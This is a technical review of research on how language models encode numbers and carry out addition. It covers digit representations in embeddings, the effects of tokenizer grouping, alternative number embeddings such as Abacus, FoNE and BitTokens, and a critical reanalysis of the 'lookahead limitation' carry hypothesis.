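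Some evidence also suggests that models trained on text do not build the last digit only from remainders modulo 2 and 5. In the 300-million-parameter Transformer trained on the original text, $\kappa$ was 96.1 for modulo 2, 63.5 for modulo 5 and 85.4 for modulo 10. The probe predicted the last digit correctly 87% of the time, but the remainder modulo 5 only 71% of the time. If the last digit were available only through the two smaller remainders, a probe would need both and could not do better than it does on modulo 5 alone. The embeddings must therefore contain something specific to each last digit. A ten-position circle would fit this result, because it puts 2 and 7, which have the same remainder modulo 5, on opposite sides.

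Decimal writing explains the most common features, but larger models also have features that it doesn't explain. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. For modulo 3, $\kappa$ was at chance in GPT-2 but 99.8 in Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3 also scored 84.4 for modulo 7. A number's remainder modulo 3 depends on all its digits together, so a linear probe could not read it from separate digit circles.

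### Do digits resist noise better?

Levy and Geva's suggested reason for storing digits at all is that they tolerate noise better than a single value does. To check this fairly, one can give each code the same total variance and compare how far apart it places the closest pair of numbers. For a code with $k$ digits in base $b$, each on its own circle of equal size, this distance is

$$d = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sin\frac{\pi}{b},$$

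if the total variance is 1.

| Code for the numbers 0 to 999 | Digits needed | Distance between the closest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Number line | – | 0.003 |
| Base 32 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Base 10 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Base 5 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Base 4 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Base 3 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Base 2 | 10 | 0.63 |

The decimal code keeps numbers about 100 times as far apart as the number line does, so Levy and Geva are right that digits resist noise much better. Copying the number line into more dimensions would not make it more resistant unless its total variance also increased. But bases 2 to 5 resist noise even better than base 10, so noise resistance can't explain why models use base 10. Levy and Geva attribute the choice of base to the training data, not to noise resistance.

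The way models learn also favours exact codes. Training penalises any wrong token and gives no credit for 834 when the answer is 833. A digit code's errors may be large, but their size adds no penalty as long as they are rare. Yet single-token addition requires the same exactness, and the models trained on it in *Convergent Evolution* did not develop readable last digits in their embeddings. The need for exact answers is evidently not enough to produce the structure in embeddings, although the digits that Baeumel and colleagues found in later layers partly support the argument.

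Research on the brain shows similar advantages and limits of such codes. Grid cells, which help animals track their position, fire at regular intervals in space. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) notes that the resolution of a population of grid cells grows exponentially with its size, while resolution grows only linearly for cells that each respond to a single place. But *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) explains that grid-cell codes correct errors by leaving most combinations of positions unused. Three decimal digits use all 1,000 combinations, so if noise moves a 7 all the way to an 8, the result is another valid number and the error can't be detected from the digits alone.

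A model with a digit code can therefore correct errors from noise only if the noise is too small to reach the next digit and a later layer rounds each digit back to its correct value. Other features, such as whether the number is odd or even, could reveal some larger errors.

### The tens and hundreds digits

Remainders modulo 10 give only the units digit, so the 3 and the 7 in 375 need another explanation.

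*Convergent Evolution* also includes probes on longer numbers, up to 999,999. At the last token, in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, $\kappa$ was 98.5 for the last two digits and 92.1 for the last three. However, nine tenths of these numbers have six digits, and their last token is the last three digits. A probe could do well by recognising that token, whether or not the hidden state has a separate tens digit. Kadlčík and colleagues provide better evidence. They recovered the exact values of unseen number tokens from their embeddings, which requires information about the tens and hundreds, although not necessarily as separate digits.

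A probe may be able to read the hundreds digit from an approximate representation of a number's size. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why models place months on a circle and years along a curve. They proved that if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them, such as the number of months from April to June, then simple word embeddings consist of waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest. If numbers of similar size also tend to occur together, their embeddings should contain strong slow waves, which a probe could use to tell the 300s from the 400s. But Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and places, not on the numbers from 0 to 999.

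The same account works less well for the tens digit, which needs a wave with a period of about 100. In the theory, the power of the faster waves is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their frequency, so a wave of period 100 would have only about 1% of the power of one with period 1000. The strong signals that Feucht and colleagues found at periods 50 and 100 came from hidden states in which Llama had already computed a sum, so they are weak evidence of what it learned from text.

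Another possible source is spelling. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) reports that language models learn a lot about the letters in their tokens, although their input doesn't separate the letters. One suggested reason is that tokenizers split the same word differently in different places. They also do this with numbers. A three-digit tokenizer splits 1375 into 137 and 5, but 1,375 into 1, a comma and 375. A model trained on both forms could benefit from learning that 137 ends in 7 and that 375 has a 7 in the middle.

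Letters may be harder to read from embeddings than digits, however. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) could not extract letters from token embeddings with a linear classifier and had to use a nonlinear one. Every combination of three digits has its own token, so number tokens are much more regular than words, which could make their digits easier to learn. Probing for the tens and hundreds digits in the models trained on altered text would help test these explanations, but *Convergent Evolution* reports only remainders up to 10 for those models.

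## Numbers that span several tokens

Most experiments on digit codes in models with three-digit tokens have used numbers below 1000, each of which is a single token. Longer numbers are split into several tokens. For example, Llama 3 receives 1234 as 123 followed by 4, and the last token starts with the same embedding as the number 4 on its own. Every number from 1000 to 1999 that ends in 4 also has this last token, so before the first attention layer, a probe there could not distinguish between 101 numbers below 2000. It can decode the 1, 2 and 3 from the last token only after attention has brought in information from the earlier token.

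### Collecting the digits at the last token

Levy and Geva averaged their scores only from layer 3 on, after attention has had a few layers in which to combine a number's digits. The probe for each digit also had to read it from different positions within a token. For example, the hundreds digit of 375 is the first digit of its token, while the hundreds digit of 1234 is the middle digit of the second-to-last token.

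The simplest explanation for the probe's success is that, from about layer 3 on, Llama stores the hundreds digit the same way wherever it came from. But Levy and Geva trained the probe on both numbers below 1000 and longer ones, so it could also have learned two separate readings and added them together. Training a probe only on the shorter numbers and testing it on the longer ones would distinguish the two explanations.

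*Convergent Evolution* reports a $\kappa$ of 92.1 for the last three digits of longer numbers in Llama 3 8B. This is only weak evidence that the model assembles those digits from several tokens, because most of the numbers have all three in their last token. A probe that recognised this token and guessed any missing digits would reach a $\kappa$ of about 91. Llama 3.2 1B scored below that, at 88.4.

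The result for GPT-2, the smallest model in the test, is better evidence. Its tokenizer has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers irregularly, so the last token often lacks the hundreds digit. GPT-2's $\kappa$ of 98.1 is hard to explain unless attention supplied the missing digits. The paper also reports that probes could read remainders modulo 10,000. In Llama, this would require a digit from an earlier token, but the paper's table of scores stops at modulo 1000. The clearest evidence for Llama is still Štefánik and colleagues' near-perfect recovery of the digit group before the last token.

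### Which token holds the thousands

To use the digits, the model also needs their place values, which it can work out only at a later token. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at 123 is the same whether the number ends there or continues with 4 or 456. The 1 could therefore stand for a hundred, a thousand or a hundred thousand.

With Llama 3's tokenizer, a token of one or two digits is always the last in its number, so the 4 in 1234 also marks the end of the number. The 456 in 123456 does not, because more digits could follow. Only the next token shows whether the number has ended, as is the case after every digit with a single-digit tokenizer.

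The next table shows how a token's value changes as the number gets longer.

| Number | Grouped from the left | Value of the token 456 | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 123, 456 | 456 | 123, 456 |
| 1234567 | 123, 456, 7 | 4,560 | 1, 234, 567 |
| 12345678 | 123, 456, 78 | 45,600 | 12, 345, 678 |

With grouping from the right, the last token always contains the hundreds, tens and units. With grouping from the left, digit positions are fixed only when counted from the front, so the fourth digit always begins the second token. The calculator module in *IGC* uses this regularity to read a number's digits from the left, then finds where the number ends and shifts the digits into their proper columns. A language model without such a module has to learn some equivalent of this shift. The probing results above show that digits reach the last token, but not how the model tracks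 their positions.

### Adding numbers whose groups don't line up

Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction of grouping affects addition in OpenAI's models from 2023. They couldn't change the tokenizer, so they controlled the grouping with commas, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080. This works because no token contains both digits and a comma. They gave the models problems with addends of seven to nine digits, and each problem followed eight solved examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

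The commas probably helped because they grouped the digits from the right. Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations on GPT-3.5. One was that people often write large numbers with commas, and the other was that the extra tokens gave the model more steps in which to compute. Unusual separators such as # worked about as well as commas, which counts against the first explanation. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which counts against the second.

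Their main example shows what goes wrong.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second addend | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With grouping from the right, each token of the answer covers the same columns as the tokens above it. For example, the last groups, 080 and 456, add up to 536. With grouping from the left, the first groups add up to 1182, and a carry from the next groups makes this 1183. The first token of the answer has room only for 118, so the 3 goes at the start of the second token and all the later digits shift.

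This shift occurs whenever the answer is longer than both addends, and those were the problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong. In a larger set of 1,300 problems with digits grouped from the left, it solved about 94% of those whose answer was as long as one of the addends, but only 8.25% of those whose answer was longer. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit's place falls in the first group of the addends but in the second token of the answer, like the 3 of 1183.

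Misalignment explains where the error begins, but not why the model got the fifth, sixth and seventh digits wrong less consistently, even though they shift too. The wrong values of the fourth digit were widely spread, and values off by one were only slightly more common than others, so missed carries can't account for most of them. The number of carries in a problem also had no clear effect on accuracy.

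GPT-3.5 could evidently line up the addends. In two thirds of the problems that it solved 94% of the time, the addends had different lengths, so their groups did not match. It struggled instead to write an answer whose groups were shifted relative to those of both addends. Most of the remaining errors, with either direction of grouping, were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

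When the examples led GPT-3.5 to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as if the problem had contained commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. So the model could regroup digits in writing, but did not do so internally.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assumed was a smaller model. The effect no longer seems to seriously hinder addition in large models. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well at addition even with little or no written reasoning, although the researchers could not rule out that some of them used a hidden calculator.

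### One digit at a time or three at once

Developers still use both schemes. Dutulescu and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI's latest open models have three-digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues found that only about 10% of 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 stated how the models split numbers. In 69% of the papers, researchers compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference. Some differences that they attributed to reasoning may therefore come from the tokenizer.

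Token size changes what a model has to do in each step. To answer 347 + 231, a single-digit model chooses among ten digits three times, while a three-digit model chooses once among a thousand tokens. Random guessing would produce 578 one time in a thousand either way, but the two models get different feedback during training. If the single-digit model would have written 573, training reinforces the 5 and the 7 and corrects only the last digit. The three-digit model gets feedback that 573 is wrong, but not that two of its digits are right.

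Baeumel and colleagues trained small addition models that show the effect of this difference. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions for each combination of tokens.

| Operands | Answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Three-digit tokens | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Three-digit token | 98.9% |
| Three-digit tokens | Three-digit token | 85.3% |

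These figures only partly support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the form of the answer matters most. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, splitting the operands into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the form of the operands can also matter, at least for the best models of each kind.

The model that used three-digit tokens throughout got the hundreds digit right 96.4% of the time, the tens digit 92.2% and the units digit 85.7%. Almost every wrong answer therefore had a wrong units digit, and most had the right hundreds digit. The model seems more likely to be estimating the size of the sum than computing three independent digits.

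These models wrote the units digit first, which makes the single-digit task as easy as possible because each digit depends only on columns the model has already handled. Ordinary text puts the leading digit first, so a single-digit model must also account for any carry from digits it has not yet written.

In a broader comparison, Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text and several kinds of arithmetic. The single-digit models also consistently outperformed the three-digit ones here, but they needed the most tokens, which makes them more expensive to run. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger tokens could also help with longer numbers, because the model has to carry across a token boundary only once every three digits.

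### Telling the model each digit's position

If a model has trouble working out digit positions, its designers can supply them. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) did this with Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Their models use single-digit tokens and write all numbers with the units digit first. The model adds a second learned vector to each digit's embedding, which depends only on how far the digit is from the start of its number. All units digits therefore get the same vector, all tens digits get another, and so on. The model can use these vectors to find the digits that belong in the same column.

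A model trained only on short numbers would never learn the vectors for the higher positions. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the count at a random value between 1 and 100 during training. If the value was 40, the digits of a three-digit number received vectors 40, 41 and 42, and every other number in the batch also started at 40. Operands had up to 20 digits and answers up to 21, so training could reach vector 120. For testing, the count always started at 1.

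After training on numbers of at most 20 digits, standard models added longer numbers, of up to 100 digits, with 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% in models that reused the same layers several times and received the input again at each repetition. Some models could add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, while the best earlier method had reached two and a half times. This is good evidence that the main obstacle for these small models was finding the right column rather than adding the digits.

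The improvement did not extend equally to other tasks. Models with Abacus embeddings multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly, but only within the lengths they had trained on. For sorting, the embeddings helped with longer numbers but not with longer lists.

McLeish and colleagues did not test the method on ordinary language, where the order of digits would be a problem because counting from the start of a number gives a digit's place value only if the units come first. In ordinary writing, 1234 starts with the thousands digit and 123 with the hundreds digit. A program could count the digits of an input number in advance, but the length of an answer isn't known when the model starts to write it.

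### One token for the whole number

Another solution is to avoid splitting numbers at all. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, proposed Fourier Number Embedding, which replaces the learned embedding with a fixed pattern of waves. Each number becomes one token, and each digit position gets two components of its vector, a cosine and a sine. The periods are 10, 100, 1000 and so on. The number 1234 would have these angles:

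| Period | Part of the number that sets the angle | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 144° |
| 100 | 34 | 122.4° |
| 1000 | 234 | 84.2° |
| 10,000 | 1234 | 44.4° |

FoNE represents numbers on smooth circles, but it decodes the answer one digit at a time. For each digit position, it compares the two output components with the ten points that represent 0 to 9 and selects the closest. It therefore combines smooth waves for the input with separate digits for the output, two kinds of representation that are hard to tell apart in ordinary language models.

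Zhou and colleagues compared FoNE with single-digit tokens, ordinary tokens that can contain several digits, and xVal. xVal is a value code by design, because it represents every number by the same learned vector multiplied by the number's value. The table gives accuracy after training on each task and, in brackets, how many tokens the largest number takes.

| Method | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
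|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 98.56% (1) |
| Single-digit tokens | 99.85% (7) | 99.71% (5) | 81.21% (8) |
| Multi-digit tokens | 97.94% (3) | 91.66% (2) | 8.05% (3) |
| xVal | 0.44% (1) | 3.41% (1) | 0% (1) |

FoNE needed 1/64 as much data as either kind of ordinary token to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition. Zhou and colleagues also report that a 38-million-parameter model trained from scratch with FoNE outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all three operations.

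xVal's failure fits the argument that a single quantity is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, but it also results partly from xVal's design. Language models rescale each vector in normalisation steps, which interfere with information stored in the vector's length. According to Kreitner and colleagues, xVal has to squeeze all numbers into the range from −5 to 5 to limit this problem, which leaves little precision.

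Normalisation also helps explain why circles work better than a plain list of digits. Zhou and colleagues tried representing 567 as the components 5, 6 and 7. But 888 and 999 then differ only in the length of their vectors, and normalisation makes them nearly identical. On a circle, every digit is the same distance from the centre, so the digits stay distinct after rescaling. The digit list's best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six.

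A version with periods 2, 5 and 10 for each digit was as accurate as one with period 10 alone. With only period 5, accuracy on addition fell to about 1.5%, because a circle of period 5 puts 2 and 7 at the same point. Accuracy was no better with period 7.

Multiplication is harder for this kind of code. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles, but no similar shortcut gives the angles of their product. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to recover the digits from the waves, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back. In their experiments, FoNE learned addition but had difficulty with multiplication and division. The 98.56% in the table is compatible with this result, because Zhou and colleagues trained each model on a single task and multiplied only three-digit numbers, whereas Kreitner and colleagues trained one model on several tasks with numbers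 of up to 15 significant digits.

Very long numbers must still be split, because ordinary computer arithmetic is exact only to about 15 digits. Zhou and colleagues divided such numbers into groups of five digits, encoded each group, and joined the results into one vector. An eight-layer model then added numbers of up to 60 digits with an average accuracy of 97.42%, producing each answer in a single step. They also found that encoding individual digits with FoNE consistently improved the accuracy of a model with Abacus embeddings, which was trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested on numbers of up to 50.

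Producing a whole answer in one step can be a disadvantage. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models to calculate the mean of a list, models using either kind of ordinary token outperformed those using any of the single-token methods. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps, which let a model work out its answer one piece at a time.

Their own method, BitTokens, also uses one token per number but stores the number in binary. It was nearly perfect at comparisons and the four basic arithmetic operations, and it worked better with base 2 than with base 10. Base 10 has no special advantage for calculation when designers choose the representation.

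## Carries: how many digits ahead the model looks

In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts two columns to the right, so a model that generates one digit at a time has to anticipate that carry. Baeumel and colleagues argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3 8B without training them further on arithmetic.

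### What a probe finds before the first digit

The researchers trained linear probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 others. All the answers had three digits. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing.

In Llama 3, probes could read all three digits well, as expected of a model that writes the whole answer as one token. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) similarly reports that, for three-digit sums, probes detected carries at all three digit positions with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well, but their accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that these models ignore the units when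 they write the hundreds digit.

The low score doesn't establish that, because at this point the model needs only the carry from the units column, not the units digit itself. Suppose the hidden state encoded whether there was a carry and nothing else about the units. If there is a carry, the most likely units digit is 0, which comes from 9 of the 45 possible digit pairs. If there is no carry, it is 9, which comes from 10 of the other 55. A probe that always predicted the most likely digit would be right 19% of the time. A score just below 24% is therefore compatible with a hidden state that encodes the units carry perfectly. A probe trained on the carry itself would have been a better test.

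### The one-digit lookahead rule

Baeumel and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a rule that makes numerical predictions. With $k$ operands, the units column can produce a carry of at most $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, which is 1 for two operands. To estimate the carry into column $i$, the rule takes the column sum to its right, $t_{i-1}$, and tries both the smallest and the largest carry that this column might itself receive:

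$$c_i^{\text{low}} = \lfloor t_{i-1}/10 \rfloor, \qquad c_i^{\text{high}} = \lfloor (t_{i-1} + c_{\max})/10 \rfloor.$$

If the two values differ, the rule picks one at random with equal probability. It then adds the chosen carry to the column sum $t_i$ and writes the last digit of the result.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with an incoming carry. The outgoing carry is 1 either way, so the rule correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the hundreds digit. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the outgoing carry is 0 or 1 depending on the units, and the rule gives 3 or 4 with equal probability. With two operands, 9 is the only column sum for which the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one.

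### Testing each kind of carry

The researchers then wrote five sets of 100 problems that differ in how carries affect the hundreds digit. The table shows how often each model got that digit right.

| Dataset | Carries | Example | Rule | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | None, and the tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| DS2 | From the units, stopping at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
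| DS3 | Cascading from the units to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| DS4 | Directly from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DS5 | None, but the tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Llama 3 8B, which writes these answers as single tokens, scored 99% or 100% on all five. The other models made nearly all their mistakes on DS3 and DS5, where the rule doesn't determine the carry. After a wrong first digit, they often adjusted the rest of the answer to stay close to the correct value. A model that started its answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 tended to write 391 rather than 301, and one that started its answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 tended to write 400.

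But the models did too well on DS3 and DS5 for the rule to be right. The tens digits add up to 9 in both datasets, so a model with no information about the units can't tell them apart. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would score about 70% on DS3 and 30% on DS5. Whatever the percentage, the two scores should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. These totals are too far above 100% to be chance, so all three models must be getting some information from the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to predict a carry when it is unsure. That would explain its 94% on DS3, but it should then have scored about 6% on DS5 instead of 80%.

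Model size also seems to matter, although the paper describes the limit as independent of it. Gemma 2 9B did much better on these cases than Gemma 2 2B.

### What the rule predicts for random problems

According to the paper, the rule should get the first digit of a two-operand sum right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to guess for only one of them:

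$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 0.974.$$

This calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, while only one adds up to 0 and one to 18. With random digits, 10% of cases require a guess, so the rule's accuracy should be 95%. Excluding answers above 999, as the researchers did, changes this by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A model that sees only the hundreds and tens digits can do better than toss a coin when the tens add up to 9. Only 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits produce a carry, so its best strategy is to always assume no carry, which would be right in 55% of those cases and 95.5% overall. On the paper's own problems, this strategy would be about 96% accurate, because the limit on the answers excludes some of the cascading carries.

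| Model | No solved example | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |

Gemma 2 9B's accuracy is well above this bound and also above the 97.4% in the paper. It makes less than a third as many errors as the best possible one-digit lookahead would. But its error rate does match its scores on DS3 and DS5, which imply an overall accuracy of about 98.5%. In the first version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues tested the older Gemma 7B, which reached 97.1% without an example and 98.0% with one.

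The rates for Mistral and Gemma 2 2B are compatible with the bound, but they don't show that limited lookahead accounts for these models' errors. Mistral's scores on the five datasets imply an accuracy of about 97% on random problems. It got 94.0%, so roughly half its errors probably had some other cause.

### More than two operands

Larger carries make more column sums ambiguous. With four operands, the units column can produce a carry of up to 3, so the rule can only provide a guess when the next column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. The outgoing carry is 2 if the carry from the units is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is 2 or 3.

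If the digits are random, the column sum is equally likely to end in any digit. For up to ten operands, $k - 1$ of the ten possible endings are ambiguous, and the rule's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}.$$

This gives 85% for four operands, not the 87.8% in the paper. The gap between the two calculations narrows as $k$ grows, and both show a steep decline. The paper calls its predictions a "very precise upper bound" on the models' accuracy.

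However, most of the predicted decline comes from assuming that the model picks between the two carries with equal probability. With four operands, a column sum ending in 7 produces an extra carry only if the units carry 3, which happens about 2% of the time, so a model should assume there is no extra carry. The fourth column of the next table shows the accuracy of a model that looks only at the next column but always picks the more likely carry. The last two columns show Mistral's measured accuracy without a solved example, from the first version of the paper.

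| Operands | Paper's prediction | Random digits, coin toss | Random digits, likelier carry | Mistral: hundreds digit | Mistral: units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95.1% | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 95.1% | 72.3% | 49.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 94.5% | 64.3% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 93.8% | 43.6% | 15.7% |

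Looking only one column ahead would therefore lower a model's accuracy very little, even with eight operands. Mistral's decline must have another cause, such as poor predictions of the carry or trouble adding the columns themselves.

Results for the units digit suggest the second explanation. The units column never receives a carry, so it requires no lookahead, yet Mistral's accuracy there fell even faster than on the hundreds digit. Some of these errors may have followed from mistakes earlier in the answer. But the model is apparently poor at adding four or more digits in a single column, which would also lower its accuracy on the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that models fall short of the rule on sums with eight or more operands, and suspect that such sums are rare in the training data.

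A fairer test would extend DS1 to DS5 from two operands to four, comparing problems in which the next column determines the carry with problems in which it doesn't. If the short lookahead causes the decline, only the second kind should get much harder with more operands.

### Carries between tokens

Llama 3's perfect scores on DS3 and DS5 show that it can handle cascading carries within a token. To test carries between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two groups of three digits. To write the first group correctly, it needs the carry from the second. If it looks only one digit past the boundary, it uses the second group's hundreds digits but not its tens digits.

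Three further datasets contain 100 problems each. DS6 has no carries, as in 111,234 + 111,514. In DS7, the hundreds column produces a carry by itself, as in 111,721 + 111,435. In DS8, a carry from the tens causes another in the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. The rule predicts errors only in DS8, and only for the thousands digit, which is the last digit of the first token.

Llama 3 8B showed a sharp drop in exactly that place. The researchers also report figures for Llama 3 70B:

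| Dataset | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS6 | 70% | 77% | 79% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| DS7 | 66% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| DS8 | 65% | 72% | 48% | 63% | 69% | 74% |

This is good evidence that cascades across a token boundary are harder for the larger model too. But the 70B model also got each digit wrong 21% to 30% of the time in DS6, where nothing carries, so most of its errors on these problems have nothing to do with lookahead. If it had guessed at random whether to carry in DS8 and otherwise done as well as in DS6 or DS7, its accuracy on the thousands digit would have been about 34% to 40%. Its measured accuracy was somewhat better, at 48%. There is also no counterpart to DS5, in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 but no carry arrives, so the results can't distinguish random guessing from a tendency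 to leave out the carry.

### Neurons that signal a carry

The most direct evidence for lookahead comes from an intervention on Gemma 2 9B. *Modular Arithmetic* had identified a group of neurons in layers 28 to 31 that respond to the tens digits while the model is still writing the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether these neurons signal a carry. They ran the model on problems such as 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and replaced these neurons' activations with those from a problem such as 347 + 482 = 829, in which the tens digits add up to 12. If the neurons signal a carry, the model should write 6 as the first digit instead of 5.

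Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The second problem's own answer starts with an 8, so if the swap had also transferred information about the hundreds, probability should have moved to 7 or 8, but nearly all of it moved to 6.

A similar swap in Llama 3 8B mostly changed the tens digit without passing on a carry. The difference may come from the tokenizer. Llama writes the tens digit in the same step as the hundreds digit, so its tens neurons have a digit to produce. Gemma needs the tens digits at this step only to find the carry.

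The experiment shows that Gemma looks at least one digit ahead, but doesn't test whether Gemma looks further. A model that took all the columns into account would also need a signal from the tens column, so it would respond to the swap in the same way. Testing the limit would require a problem in which the tens digits add up to 9 and only the units digits change.

Baeumel and colleagues also cite the absence of a units group in Gemma 2 9B. But they searched for neuron groups using only problems without carries, so they would have missed any neurons that signal a carry from the units.

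### Newer models and longer numbers

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested several more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to add two random numbers of the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length.

The one-digit rule gets about one column in 20 wrong, so it would solve around 40% of 20-digit problems and only about 1% of 100-digit ones. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at roughly 70% or more over the whole range. But we can't infer from this how far GPT-5 looks ahead in a single step, because a reasoning model can work through intermediate steps before it answers.

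Carries were still a major source of error, especially for Claude Opus 4.1. Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit in each answer and counted what they call close carry errors, where the digit is one too high and the next column's total, including its incoming carry, is 9, or the digit is one too low and that total is 10. These were far more common than other carry errors. Together with errors in lining up the two numbers, they accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came from misalignment.

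Close carries include more than the cases that are ambiguous under the lookahead rule. A total of 9 can come from digits that add up to 9, or from digits that add up to 8 with an incoming carry. A total of 10 can come from digits that add up to 9 with an incoming carry, or to 10 without one. Digit sums of 8 and 10 determine the outgoing carry regardless of the incoming one, so the rule predicts no errors there, but they make up nearly half of all close carries. Bie and colleagues don't report the ambiguous and unambiguous cases separately. Errors in the unambiguous cases would suggest that the model makes a noisy estimate and rounds it the wrong way. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise treats digits that are off by one as lost or invented carries.

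Bie and colleagues also found that the errors behave largely as if they were independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability $p$, it should solve a problem with $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. They tested for independence using the position of the first error in problems with 15 close carries. Gemma 3 27B fit best, while several other models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry. A model with a short lookahead that guessed at random would also make independent errors, so this pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

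### Writing the steps or the lowest digit first

A model doesn't need lookahead if it works from right to left. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, the digit it has just written and the operand digits in the same column determine the next carry, so the model never has to trace a cascade of carries back to where it began. For example, if the operand digits add up to 9 and the model has written 0, the column must have received a carry and produced another, but if it has written 9, there was no carry.

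Writing the units digit first removes the need to look ahead for carries, but this helps only if the model can write in that order. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied two-, four- and six-digit addition in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The final model's accuracy was 85.9% in the usual order and 56.9% when the answer had to start with the units digit. An earlier checkpoint's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. The two orders used different problems, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. Removing the need for lookahead evidently doesn't make up for an unfamiliar format.

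Written reasoning steps had a smaller but positive effect. On the problems that the final model finished in both conditions, its accuracy was 86.9% when it gave only the answer and 93.1% when it reasoned step by step first. Two earlier checkpoints showed no clear improvement.

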